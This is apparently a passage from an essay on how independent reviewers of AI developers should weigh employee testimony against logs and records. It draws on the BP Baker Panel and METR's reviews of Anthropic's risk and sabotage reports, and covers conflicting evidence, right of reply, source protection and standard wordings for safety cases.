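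An interviewer who asked whether staff checked the disks could have received an honest "yes". A reviewer who only confirmed that the logs existed would also have been reassured. The consultants found the hazard because they looked at the equipment and read the numbers. They immediately told the refinery's managers, and BP quickly corrected the hazard.

The panel concluded that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions and leaks. The panel found significant problems at all five refineries, though Cherry Point, in Washington state, had a very open and trusting environment.

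The panel reviewing BP had no power to compel evidence. BP withheld legally privileged documents, some sensitive material and certain emails, and nobody ran a general search of its email. The panel also had no comparable data from other companies, so it could not say whether BP was better or worse than they were. These limits would apply to most private reviews of AI developers too.

### When testimony and records conflict

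The reviewer first checks that the testimony and the record refer to the same thing. An engineer may say a test ran on Monday in California, while the log, kept in London time, records it as Tuesday. Two people may also have different versions of the model in mind, or one may count a restarted run as a crash and the other may not.

If the conflict remains, he asks how the record was made. A signed form is the signer's statement, and may be no more reliable than what a colleague says in an interview. In the invented release, two people signed to confirm that they had each read every flagged conversation, but a member of the team says that they split the work. If the access log shows that one of them opened 300 conversations in nine minutes, or less than two seconds each, it supports the team member's account over the form.

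If the log contradicts the witness, the reviewer should also let her explain. He can show her records from several tests and ask what might account for the difference. She may correct herself, or point out that the logging program was switched off that week. He needs to check this explanation too, since people can invent reasons for their mistakes in good faith.

When no record of an event exists, how much this matters depends on whether the event would normally have left one. Suppose the reviewer thinks it equally likely that a meeting did or did not take place. If 90% of such meetings leave a calendar entry, finding none lowers the probability that it took place to about 9%. If only 30% leave an entry, the probability falls only to about 41%. The company's deletion schedule matters for the same reason. If the company deletes messages after 30 days, an empty thread is not evidence that no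 older messages were sent. If the company's own rules require a record and nobody can produce it, its absence is a finding.

If the company has kept the tested version of the model, the reviewer can repeat the biological test with stable software and see whether the score rises. Accident investigators, such as those who studied the Challenger launch, can't repeat the event in this way. The new score shows whether the reported one was too low, which is the more important question, but it doesn't prove that the original runs crashed.

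When neither records nor new tests can settle a point, the report should say so. The Baker Panel, for example, wrote that it had not found enough information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to cut costs. It could still conclude that BP had not always provided enough resources, because that finding did not depend on anyone's intentions.

### A right of reply that protects sources

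A company should be able to correct factual errors in a review before it is published. Brundage and colleagues recommend structured opportunities to do this, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions. The Baker Panel gave BP written preliminary findings of fact from the technical reviews so that BP could start fixing problems early. It also let BP comment on the report's accuracy, but kept sole responsibility for the final content.

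Citing the log instead of the person also protects the source. Writing "An engineer told us that a fifth of the runs crashed" may prompt the company to look for the engineer. Writing "The run log records software errors in 20 of 100 attempts, and we found no repeat runs" gives the company a specific claim to answer without pointing to anyone. The reviewer should also remove distinctive phrases and let the source read the relevant passage before the company does.

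A finding that rests only on testimony needs more care. The reviewer can describe the problem more broadly, for example as unreliable software in several tests, provided that this is accurate. If the company asks who said so, the reviewer can ask what records would show that the statement is wrong. If no wording is both specific enough for the company to answer and safe for the source, the reviewer should leave the allegation out unless the source accepts the risk. The reviewer can still use the allegation as a reason to run more tests.

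The company should reply by a fixed deadline and attach evidence to each correction it requests. The reviewer accepts factual corrections and publishes the company's disagreements about interpretation alongside his own view. He keeps a list of what he changed and why, so that readers can see whether the changes corrected errors or softened criticism.

Companies may also respond by changing their own documents. When METR expected Anthropic to revise the automated research section of its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix on the differences. METR recommended that readers use the original because it assessed the report as METR had first received it. METR had also published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. When both versions are available, a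 company can get credit for fixing a weak argument and readers can still see that the original argument was weak.

### Stating the strength of testimony in a safety case

Readers of a safety case need to know which of its steps rest on what staff said. In its review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR (2025) listed three forms of non-public evidence (existing internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees) and tried to indicate where such evidence had informed its conclusions. Knowing which form supported each conclusion would also help readers, because an internal document written before the review began is usually stronger evidence than an answer prepared for the reviewer.

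A reviewer could use a few standard wordings, each tied to a particular kind of support.

| Support for the claim | Wording in the report | Use in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| A record or new test that doesn't depend on the witness | "The run log records 20 crashes." | Can support a step directly |
| Several first-hand witnesses with separate knowledge | "Three people who learned of this separately described the same practice." | Can support a step if the consequences of error are limited |
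| One first-hand witness | "One person with direct knowledge described this. We found no record either way." | A reason to investigate, or a stated assumption |
| Several people with a shared source | "Staff had heard this from the same briefing." | Counts as one source |
| Testimony in conflict with a record | "Staff accounts and the access log disagree, and we could not resolve the difference." | The step remains unsupported until the company resolves it |

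In a small team, even describing a source as "one person with direct knowledge" may identify them, so the reviewer may have to write that the evidence was limited and that he has withheld the details.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to include explicit assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. For testimony, this means giving the model version and the date, as in "In March 2026, engineers described repeating every crashed run of Model X." This statement stops being evidence about current practice once the company replaces the testing software or reorganises the team.

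The METR Frontier Risk Report states that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A similar sentence could cover interviews: "Except where we say otherwise, no conclusion in this report depends on testimony alone." To write that honestly, the reviewer has to check whether each conclusion still holds without the interviews.

If a conclusion fails this test, the reviewer's response should depend on how important the conclusion is. He might accept three engineers' word that they repeat crashed runs of a minor test. He should not rely on three engineers' word about the only safeguard against a catastrophic misuse of the model, since three independent confirmations in the worked example still left a 6% chance that the claim was false. If even one well-placed engineer contradicts the company about that safeguard, the reviewer has enough reason to withhold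 support for the step until the company produces a record or allows a new test.
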